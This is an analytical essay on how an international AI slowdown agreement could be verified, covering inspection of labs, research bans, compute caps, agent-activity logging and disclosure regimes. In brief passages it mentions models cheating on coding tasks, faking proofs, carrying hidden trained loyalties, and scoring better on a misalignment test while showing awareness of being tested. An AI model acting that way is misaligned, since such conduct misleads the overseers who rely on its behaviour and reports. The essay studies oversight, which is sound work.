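A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that developers could also game the limit. Kaplan notes that making the loss look worse costs a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. He would keep the limit as an early warning and add tests of finished models. Judging from these four models, inspectors have to follow post-training research as well as large runs.

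### One experiment under three sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to try a new post-training method in which a model attempts thousands of programming tasks and is rewarded each time it writes both working code and a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. The experiment needs 500 H100s for four days, or about 9 × 10²² operations. The company says the aim is safer software, but a model that gets better at checking its own code may also get better at AI research.

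Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors could find this experiment in the researchers' messages, in the code or in the list of jobs waiting for chips. Choussat and Khoja report that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could also ask the researchers in person what the experiment is for. To find research that AI systems are doing on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute. At a company with 500,000 chips, this experiment would use only 0.1% of them, so inspectors might not get to it before it ended.

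The inspectors might also allow the post-training. Choussat and Khoja suggest exempting some fields from limits on post-training, including formally verified code, which this model would write. Without an exemption, the inspectors would test the model before and after the training. If it had improved by more than the rules allow, they could forbid its release or ban the training tasks that produced the improvement, but by then the researchers would know that the method works.

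Plan A would send the experiment to a research data center, where the company would log it for both governments' auditors and for outside readers. The experiment would be legal as long as the model stayed below the shared capability ceiling and the method didn't belong to a banned line of research. Many more people would be looking for problems than under whole-lab inspection, but they too would mostly react to results. If the method turned out to be dangerous, competitors would have read about it before it was banned.

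MIRI's treaty would probably stop the experiment before it began. The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get around the limits on operations
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for better AI chips

A Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as banned or controlled, meaning legal but monitored. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

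At 9 × 10²² operations, the company's experiment would need approval. Inspectors would check that its code used only approved methods, for instance those on a published list, which would not include a new method. The company could apply again with an approved method and a narrow model that only writes proofs. A rule based on a list is much easier to check than a rule about consequences, because inspectors compare code with the list and don't have to predict where an idea will lead. But it would also block many harmless ideas. An unlisted method in somebody's code would be useful evidence that somebody had done the research to develop it.

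### Research that needs few chips

The company might first try its idea on a much smaller model. MIRI's draft bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so the company could keep a cluster of 16 or fewer in any office. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about two weeks. MIRI cites early research that found about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations studied had been developed with less computing power than 16 H100s supply. Chip controls alone would therefore block only about a third of such work.

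The list of approved methods helps because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and researchers could not test an unapproved method at scale on monitored chips. A covert project with its own hidden chips could still run such tests.

A verifier would have to watch people to find small-scale research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes "high-risk" organizations and researchers, who are relatively likely to do important forbidden work because their legal work is similar or because they have the expertise and resources. Governments could concentrate interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work on them. Interviewing 500 people four times a year would take 2,000 interviews, which a few dozen staff could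 manage, while interviewing 50,000 people that often would take 200,000.

A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. At the current rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in four years. At the slower rate, that reduction would take about twelve and a half years. This would be a large gain for a fairly small program, but the figure is a guess, and it assumes that people still do the research, when a few little-known engineers with a capable AI model might one day be able to replace those 500.

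### Limits on AI systems that do research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It based these figures on ratings from its own models, so an inspector from a rival country would want to repeat the measurement with other judges.

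Choussat and Khoja suggest a cap on how long agents work alone. Inspectors could measure this from logs of when a person gave an instruction and when a person next looked at the work, but they would do better to add up all the work that follows from a single human instruction. With an eight-hour cap on elapsed time, one instruction could start a thousand agents, which would do 8,000 hours of work before anyone looked.

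*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a logging system for AI companies that could provide the records needed to monitor AI research. For each research job, the company would record the owner, the code, the data, the type of chip and the hours used. It would also record which agent started the job and which jobs and agents it started in turn. An inspector could then trace a chain of automated work back to a person. The parties would still have to define what counts as a human check, because an engineer could approve 200 pages of results in a minute without reading them.

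How long an agent works may also be a poor measure of its independence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from tasks specified by someone else, such as fixing a broken button, to designing their own approach and then to deciding which problems to work on. An agent that spends a week fixing buttons is less worrying than one that spends an hour choosing the next research direction. Inspectors could limit the kinds of decisions agents make, but they would have to read the agents' work to enforce that limit, while they could enforce a time limit using only timestamps.

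A limit on compute for internal use would restrict how many AI agents a company can use for its own research. The logs Dean and Larsen propose would record internal work, customers' requests and idle chips separately. In their example of a company without limits, capabilities research uses 64 percent of compute and customers' requests use 19 percent. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

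The effect of a percentage cap fades as a company buys more chips. Lowering research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, its researchers would regain their original amount of compute in about 19 months. A deal that lets chip production continue would need to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap in H100-equivalents.

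Inspectors also can't assume that all internal research happens on internal compute. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could use its public models, or another company's models, to do research. Either use would look like ordinary customer traffic.

A ban on AI systems starting training runs would be the easiest rule to build into software. The program that assigns chips to jobs could refuse any training run without a named person's approval. The ban would need to exempt runs below a certain size, because agents may train tiny models as a routine part of other tasks, such as filtering data. Inspectors would also need a way to detect rubber-stamping. They could pick approved runs at random and ask whoever approved each one what it was meant to find out. If the approver couldn't explain, an AI system had in effect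 started the run.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland estimates would delay it by about two weeks if the policy stayed in place throughout.

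Inspectors would have to confirm that no internal job ran the new model during the waiting period, and the parties would have to agree on how much better a model must be to count as new. Most of this work concerns domestic slowdowns by American companies, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its domestic proposals as promising for an international deal too. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and describes combining the two as ideal.

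Delaying only the large training runs would slow AI progress much less. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, and Lifland estimates from his model that this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime, and the company can use them all at once when the run begins.

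### Safety work that makes models more capable

Under any of these limits, a company has a reason to describe its research as safety work. Sometimes research that really is safety work will also make AI more powerful. For example, if a company trains a model to stop cheating on programming tasks, the model becomes more honest and probably also finishes more real work.

Choussat and Khoja would exempt training that makes models harder to manipulate or less inclined to misbehave. Dean and Larsen are much stricter. They count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that they lack a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. This strictness does less harm under a cap than under a ban, because a project that improves both capabilities and safety uses part of the company's allowance but remains legal.

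机器之心 reports Kaplan's data on how four Claude models scored in an automated test for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the one with the largest and strongest pretrained base. If that pattern held, a company could defend a bigger training run as a safety measure. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the model with the best score also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

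Inspectors could test a model on AI research tasks before and after safety training, and treat the work as capabilities research if the model's scores rose by more than an agreed amount. This would catch direct gains but miss a technique that helped the test model only a little and a larger model a great deal.

### Can inspectors start without new technology?

Choussat and Khoja say that whole-lab inspection needs no new invention, and some of it is already happening. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are meant to get roughly the same access as employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also got extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

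Evidence about AI research can be harder to interpret than a warhead count. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to fit it together. Inspectors under a deal would see the redacted material too, but they would face the same ambiguity, and the company they were inspecting would have more to hide.

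A government that wanted to cheat could also interfere with the logs, which are kept on the company's own systems. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to evade it. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company allowed to use 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent. To reduce the error further, inspectors would have to compare the logs with what the chips computed. The network taps and replay clusters needed for that are still in development.

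Faking a whole company's records would be hard, because hundreds of people would have to keep their messages, code, experiments and interview answers consistent for years. A cheater would find it easier to do the forbidden work somewhere else, which inspectors would have to detect by counting chips and searching for hidden sites.

#### Too much to read

Inspectors would also have far more material than they could read. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. Contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) cautions against treating this as an eightfold increase in research, and infers from standard economic models that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output. Inspectors who tried to read everything would therefore fall behind faster than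 the research advanced.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that they don't count as capabilities research. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be chosen. If 1 percent of the compute for these projects went to mislabeled capabilities research, one report would have a 26 percent chance of including an example, and a year of reports would almost certainly include one. But if readers recognized only one in five of the mislabeled projects in the reports, the chance of catching any in a year would fall to about 79 percent. Research that used only a few chips would rarely appear in the sample.

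AI could do the first review of a company's records. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use the company's own agents or trusted outside models to search them for possible violations. A rival government would have little reason to trust a reviewer built by the inspected company. The government could test the reviewer by planting some fake violations in the records and counting how many it found. It could also run a second model from another developer on the same records.

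Inspectors could therefore enter the labs now, without new technology, and learn a great deal, particularly about large projects that many employees know about. They could not yet be confident of catching a small project that a government was helping to hide.

### Who decides what the rules allow?

In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which lets a model pick up new skills on the job from small amounts of data. The method could be very profitable, but regulators approve models by testing them before release, and a model that keeps learning may no longer match the version they tested. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. In general, a practice is banned everywhere once most nations, weighted by bargaining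 power, consider it unsafe.

One critic faults the AI Futures Project's plan for having no procedure to settle such disputes. In the critic's view, the main purpose of an agreement is to narrow what the parties have to fight over, as the World Trade Organization does with its dispute settlement system. The critic also suspects that a procedure would be hard to agree on, since one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

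Under MIRI's draft, companies could send questions to the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories and rule on unclear cases. Each party would have a representative there. But MIRI concedes that it doesn't yet have a good working definition of restricted research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately leaves the boundary open. The American and Chinese representatives could also disagree on how to rule.

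Whether research may continue during a disagreement may matter more than how the disagreement is resolved. If research may go ahead until someone proves it dangerous, a four-day coding experiment could be over before the regulators meet. If it must wait until both sides agree, either government can hold up the other's research by objecting to everything. A fixed deadline for decisions would reduce the delays, but the parties would still have to choose whether research may proceed if the deadline passes without a decision.

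Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training or internal use of a model through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving governments this power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because people know so little about how to assess these risks.

Plan A's list of possible failures includes regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who approve risky systems because they want them to succeed. In those cases the monitoring works, but the people who receive the evidence explain it away. The threat of losing data centers might deter governments from cheating on purpose, but it would not stop an official from believing whichever explanation of the evidence is more convenient.

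The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on test results that would automatically halt a line of research. They could also require American and Chinese inspectors to write down their conclusions separately before comparing them. Neither measure would help much with evidence like METR's, which specialists found ambiguous even though the company had invited them in.

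## Who should be allowed to see the research?

More readers might have understood the evidence that METR found ambiguous better, but any of them could also have passed it to a covert project. The AI 2040 transparency plan, a supplement to Plan A, describes four regimes that handle this trade-off differently. All four have to let the American and Chinese governments check each other without relying on trust, keep model weights safe from foreign spies, and leave the public with access to capable models.

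### Four disclosure regimes

| Regime | Who sees code and experiments | Model weights | What else may leave the site | May researchers leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nobody can view them directly; approved models go to inference data centers | Almost everything, at a limited speed | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and both governments' auditors, on site | Guarded; approved models go to inference data centers | Reports that both governments have approved | Yes, from time to time |
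| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, on site | Guarded; approved models go to inference data centers | Almost nothing | No |
| No large-scale research | Nobody, because large experiments stop | Existing models stay in use | No new findings to release | Yes |

Plan A recommends the first regime. It argues that probably no one can keep algorithms secret from the most capable states, so it would be better to publish them and limit how many new ones companies develop.

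Under filtered transparency, researchers and their chips work behind a guarded boundary, and the public learns about the research from auditors' reports. The two governments could redact these reports lightly, which would be close to total transparency, or so heavily that outsiders would learn almost nothing. Researchers still leave the guarded area periodically to go home, and they take the methods they have memorized with them.

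Algorithmic security closes that route by keeping researchers and auditors on site for long periods without outside contact. One of Plan A's authors imagines that the outside world would receive only a periodic one-bit signal, a single yes or no. Even written reports would be risky, because somebody could hide other information in them. Governments would have to trust the auditors completely, since nobody outside would know enough to question their judgment.

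The fourth regime avoids the problem by banning AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors could enforce the ban with declarations and site visits, without reading anyone's code. MIRI's treaty is similar, and Plan A's scenario includes about six months of such a ban in 2029.

### How outsiders would look inside

Total research transparency depends on sorting a research data center's information into three databases. In the coding experiment described earlier, for example, a model learns to write programs along with proofs that they work. The model's weights would go into an opaque internal database, together with its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), some of the training data and some of the run's settings. No person could read this database directly, not even the company's own researchers.

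The code, the prompts and the model's written reasoning would go into an internal database that people inside the security boundary could read. Everyone else would have to request what they wanted to see. If a university group suspected that the model was learning to fake its proofs, for example, it could have an AI system inside the site read thousands of the model's attempts and write a two-page report.

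That report would go into the third database, which is public. It records everything that enters or leaves the site, including what the company's researchers do on the chips and what outsiders request. Anyone can therefore see what the university group asked and found.

The site could send out only about one megabyte a second, a limit meant to stop anyone from smuggling out model weights with the reports. Outsiders would bid for this bandwidth in a continuous auction, and a free online archive would keep a copy of whatever they bought. Describing a new method takes only a few pages, so Plan A predicts that almost all algorithms would become public immediately. Because an auction favors whoever has the most money, a company might try to outbid its critics, so regulators could reserve some of the bandwidth.

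Besides reading the research, anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centers and have the same access as an AI company's researchers. They could watch a model's loss change during training, or run their own experiments on versions saved partway through. Tech companies would still own the data centers, several of which would share a campus. American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company's logs reached the right database.

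Customers using AI for ordinary purposes could choose a service that keeps no record of their conversations, but only with models behind the frontier. Companies would have to log customers' more dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry those logs to the research data centers for safety researchers to study. AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research data centers.

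Some companies now do roughly the reverse and publish weights while keeping their methods private. An assessment from Stanford (2025) describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, as quite opaque. Anyone can download such a model, but downloading it doesn't reveal how the developer trained it.

### How much would leak?

Plan A estimates that 67 percent of progress in methods would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. The first figure is below 100 percent because "methods" here includes large datasets, many of which would stay in the opaque database. Plan A describes these figures as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts, and would welcome forecasts from security experts.

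One author used these figures to estimate how much total progress a covert project could use. He assumed that half of progress comes from methods and data and the other half from training compute. A covert project can benefit from computation somebody else has already done by stealing the trained weights. He guessed that 10 percent of weights would leak under total transparency, 1 percent under filtered transparency and 0.1 percent under algorithmic security.

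The sum for total transparency is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%, which he gives as 38 percent. The last column of this table is his guess at how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world.

| Regime | Methods leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
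| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

His table labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent figures as the share of methods "defended". This must be a mistake, because the transparency plan gives the same numbers as the share leaked, and the totals are correct only if that is what they mean. If the label were right, algorithmic security would leak about 43 percent of progress and total transparency about 22 percent, so locking researchers in would protect less than publishing their work.

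The totals depend heavily on the assumption that progress is split evenly between methods and compute. Plan A is supposed to make most progress come from compute. If compute supplied 80 percent of it, total transparency would leak about 21 percent of progress, filtered transparency 10 percent and algorithmic security 3 percent. The gap between total and filtered transparency would then be about 11 percentage points, compared with 14 under the even split.

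The estimates also leave out when methods leak. A method that leaks in its first week could help a covert project a great deal, but after five years it may be obsolete. Publication gives covert projects every method immediately, while filtering would at least delay them, so the difference between the two is probably larger than the percentages suggest.

### Why publish?

Plan A expresses more concern about bad regulation than about covert projects. Regulators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new designs to ban. If the research is secret, the only experts with current information work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies would make better critics, since each has a reason to expose another's recklessness, but they might all oppose rules that hurt the whole industry. If the evidence is public, academics and nonprofits can check it too, and courts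 can judge whether a regulator has treated a company fairly.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes assessing AI companies without such access. She works at METR, which ran a pilot study of four companies in early 2026. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish by explaining how it related to the risk that AI systems would misbehave. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could see all of them. When METR could finally talk to more people, they raised many considerations the group had missed.

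Publication would also change what companies want to discover. An AI company's main advantage over its competitors is often a better algorithm, and it would lose that advantage if everyone could see the algorithm. Neuralese is an example. Many researchers would prefer models to keep reasoning in readable text instead, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. Total transparency would weaken that reason, because a company could see that nobody else was working on neuralese and could not keep the benefit to itself if it succeeded. Under filtered transparency, a company that had made progress would still have a secret worth protecting, and a reason to persuade regulators that neuralese was safe.

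In the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one critic argues that publishing research would speed up AI progress instead of slowing it, because AI has advanced mostly through researchers giving their discoveries away. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. This history does suggest that open research can move quickly, and one of Plan A's authors accepts that many researchers would keep looking for better methods even without a financial reason. Weaker incentives to race would therefore help, but governments would still need direct limits on research.

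Open records would also make it harder to hide loyalties in a model. A company or government could secretly train an AI system to favor a political party or to obey a particular person in a crisis. If every step of training is on record, people can investigate when a model behaves suspiciously. Auditors under filtered transparency might also notice a hidden loyalty, but they could be too busy to look closely, or they might share the bias.

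Power would also be less concentrated. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier, because any company with enough money could buy chips and use the published methods. The world would not need a global regulator, since each country could regulate its own companies and see what the others were doing.

Making the research public would also make it easier to catch cheating at the declared sites. A company that wanted to disguise a forbidden training run could try to learn what a small group of auditors usually checks, but it would have much more trouble predicting what thousands of strangers might look for in its logs.

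### What publishing would cost

Publishing the research would give covert projects better methods without their having to develop them. Plan A accepts this because it expects such projects to have few chips and the deal to slow the arrival of new methods. This reasoning depends on inspectors finding most of the missing chips. If a hidden project were much larger than expected, the published research would make it more dangerous. Plan A also opposes putting researchers under surveillance to stop leaks.

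The critic in the Plan A discussion would instead let only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods. Sharing those methods with anyone else would be a serious crime, as sharing some radar and nuclear weapons technology already is. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's labs, so neither government would have to fear that the other was using secrecy to get ahead.

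Another participant asked how a deal could survive under those rules if someone discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know the method and each could use it in secret. The critic had no solution and said that the main benefit of secrecy was delay. One of Plan A's authors replied that restricting what researchers can tell each other would probably hurt public debate about AI risk. He or she was open to the restrictions if there were political will for them and someone could reduce the downsides.

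Publication could also discourage safety research. A company that paid for a new safety technique would have to share it with competitors who had paid nothing. Governments could subsidize the work, or grant temporary patents that let the inventor of a safety technique release more capable models. Subsidies are simpler. The patents would reward safety work with permission to take more risk, so regulators would have to be sure the technique worked.

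If test results became public right away, some companies might stop running valuable tests that could embarrass them, such as those that catch a model lying to its users. Under filtered transparency, a developer could share the results with auditors and a few other companies first. Regulators could also reduce this problem by requiring certain tests.

The leading companies would probably resist disclosure because they would lose some of their most valuable intellectual property, and they might be entitled to compensation. Governments could reduce the loss by having companies patent their methods, which would let everyone read them but limit who could use them for a time. That would satisfy auditors and outside critics, but a covert project would ignore the patents.

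Large parts of the American government would probably object too. Cotra calls total transparency a "very tall order" because the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments will have to settle for a more limited regime based on outside auditors, which she thinks could achieve a lot. But she says anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

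### Anthropic's redactions

Filtered transparency already exists on a small scale, though one company controls the filter. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

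METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research tested this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on the study, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held around fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let METR use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

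In its November 5 assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

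Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can check only part of the reasoning. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Someone who has only the scores could conclude that progress has barely sped up or that it is nearly three times as fast.

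Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A government deciding how urgently it needs a slowdown would want to know how good the evidence for that is. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but considers them acceptable if the report could not have been published without them. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

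Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four-company pilot that Cotra describes, says redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted. That may be partly because METR had to choose its questions so carefully that it received fewer sensitive answers. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted an October review of another part of its safety reporting, but it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

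The study of research speed was different because the evidence about risk also showed how to build better models. An auditor who wants to show that AI research is accelerating needs to describe which methods improved and by how much, and a competitor would want to know the same things. Filtered transparency would often run into this problem. One Plan A author guessed that 40 percent of safety-relevant information would get out. That looks about right for this case, since METR could publish less than half of its best evidence.

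Outsiders with access can still correct a company's public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

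A British parliamentary committee has since asked for the full METR report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding the report makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

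A slowdown deal could use the same compromise and let courts and legislatures read what the public can't. Under filtered transparency, the two governments would control the redactions, so a company could no longer veto embarrassing findings. But each government might protect its own companies, and both would have reasons to hide new methods from other countries. A legislature with access to the full reports could tell whether its government was abusing its power to redact.

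### Do rivals already have the secrets?

Choussat and Khoja defend whole-lab inspection by arguing that publishing research gives away less if spies can get it anyway. They say that employees move between AI companies all the time and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government could bribe or threaten an employee, break in through networking software, or plant spyware in equipment before it reaches the company. If a country raced ahead, they argue, its secrets would leak quickly enough to bring its rival to "algorithmic parity".

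*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI development, supports part of this. It describes China as an especially capable adversary and says other powers have likely penetrated American AI projects too. It also warns that if a national project used parts from the existing supply chain, its data centers could contain Chinese spying or sabotage devices.

This evidence shows more clearly that spies could get in than how much they have taken. A spy who gets into a company's network may miss the most important experiment, or copy some code without learning why it works. Published research is much more useful, because readers can ask questions about it and, under Plan A, run the experiments themselves.

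Even a short delay before secrets leak can be valuable. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a rival whose stolen methods are a year old needs three times as many chips to keep up. With a six-month delay, it needs about 1.7 times as many. The rival would not have parity in Choussat and Khoja's sense in either case, even if every secret eventually leaked.

Anthropic's redactions suggest that AI developers can keep some secrets. The company believes the removed information would help other developers, so it must think that at least some of them don't have it. This is weak evidence about what China knows, since Anthropic may be mistaken and a competing company has fewer ways to steal than an intelligence agency. Plan A's estimates give more support to Choussat and Khoja. If 47 percent of methods would leak from a guarded site with auditors, an ordinary company today probably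 loses a larger share.

A moderate version of the argument is therefore convincing. China and the United States can probably steal many of each other's methods, so admitting each other's inspectors would reveal less than it seems. The argument is weaker for publishing to everyone, because most countries and companies don't have comparable spy agencies. But many of them also lack the chips to use what they would learn. One participant in the Plan A discussion guesses that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If so, a small group would gain little from the published research.

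Covert government projects with tens or hundreds of thousands of hidden chips could make the most use of published methods. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them. If these projects are larger or harder to find than the team expects, its reasoning would favor filtered transparency.

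## What security would the shared information need?

Even total research transparency would keep model weights secret, and regimes that allow less disclosure would protect much more. Inspection puts these secrets at risk. The verifier needs evidence that the prover can't fake, and the prover needs to know that inspectors won't leave with its weights, methods, customers' conversations or military plans. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

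Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover's government and companies work together to hide a violation, and the verifier's government and companies work together to steal secrets. Both sides have some of the best hackers in the world, but both also want to avoid discovery. Unlike an ordinary thief, who can fail many times before succeeding, a party to the agreement could lose a great deal the first time the other side catches it. Defenders can therefore add imperfect safeguards until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

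### What each side could lose

| Asset | Rough size | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | More than 10 terabytes for GPT-4, by rumor | Material for a similar model, though much of it comes from public sources |
| Model weights | About a terabyte for a large model | A working model, without the cost of training it |
| Algorithmic secrets | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Better or cheaper versions of every model the thief trains later |
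| Customers' conversations | Often a few kilobytes each | Personal and commercial secrets |
| Military and intelligence uses | Possibly one sentence | Plans, targets or sources |

Stealing the smallest items can do as much harm as stealing the largest. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrates on weights because they combine everything that makes a model expensive: the chips, the data and the research. A thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power to run the model. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, adds that a thief could remove the model's safety training, and that the developer would lose control over who used the model.

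In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and good engineers to build a working model, but with these can build many. A covert project would probably be short of chips, so methods that save computation would be especially useful to it.

To protect military secrets, Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. They also suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which a military could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued. This would protect the military's work but make the chips harder to count and, under Plan A, harder for the rival to destroy if the agreement broke down.

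### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five levels of security, ranked by the attackers each can stop. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies.

| Security level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
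| SL3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than the criminal groups at the same level, but they already have access. The most capable states can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A rival's most advanced AI would probably be a target of the top-priority ones, so a slowdown deal needs SL5 for anything it has to keep secret. RAND considers systems at the lower levels likely to stop their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

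The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five levels to algorithmic secrets. It draws on a workshop with 20 experts and lists 44 ways to steal a secret. Six of these are new because ideas can leak through conversation or a glance at a screen. From SL2 upward, a company keeps its weights only on servers, which rules out many kinds of theft. It can't confine its methods to servers because researchers need them in code, documents, slides and conversations. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some common failures, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

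The main defense is to divide research into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it. At SL2, people informally share work only with those who need it. SL3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and SL4 separates them with encryption. At SL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Compartments make inspection harder. To judge whether a project is legal, an inspector may need to see how its parts fit together, which no employee would be allowed to know at SL5. The parties could assign different inspectors to each compartment and combine only their conclusions, but a forbidden project might look harmless in every compartment. It would be better to give a few inspectors access to everything and put them under the strictest personal restrictions.

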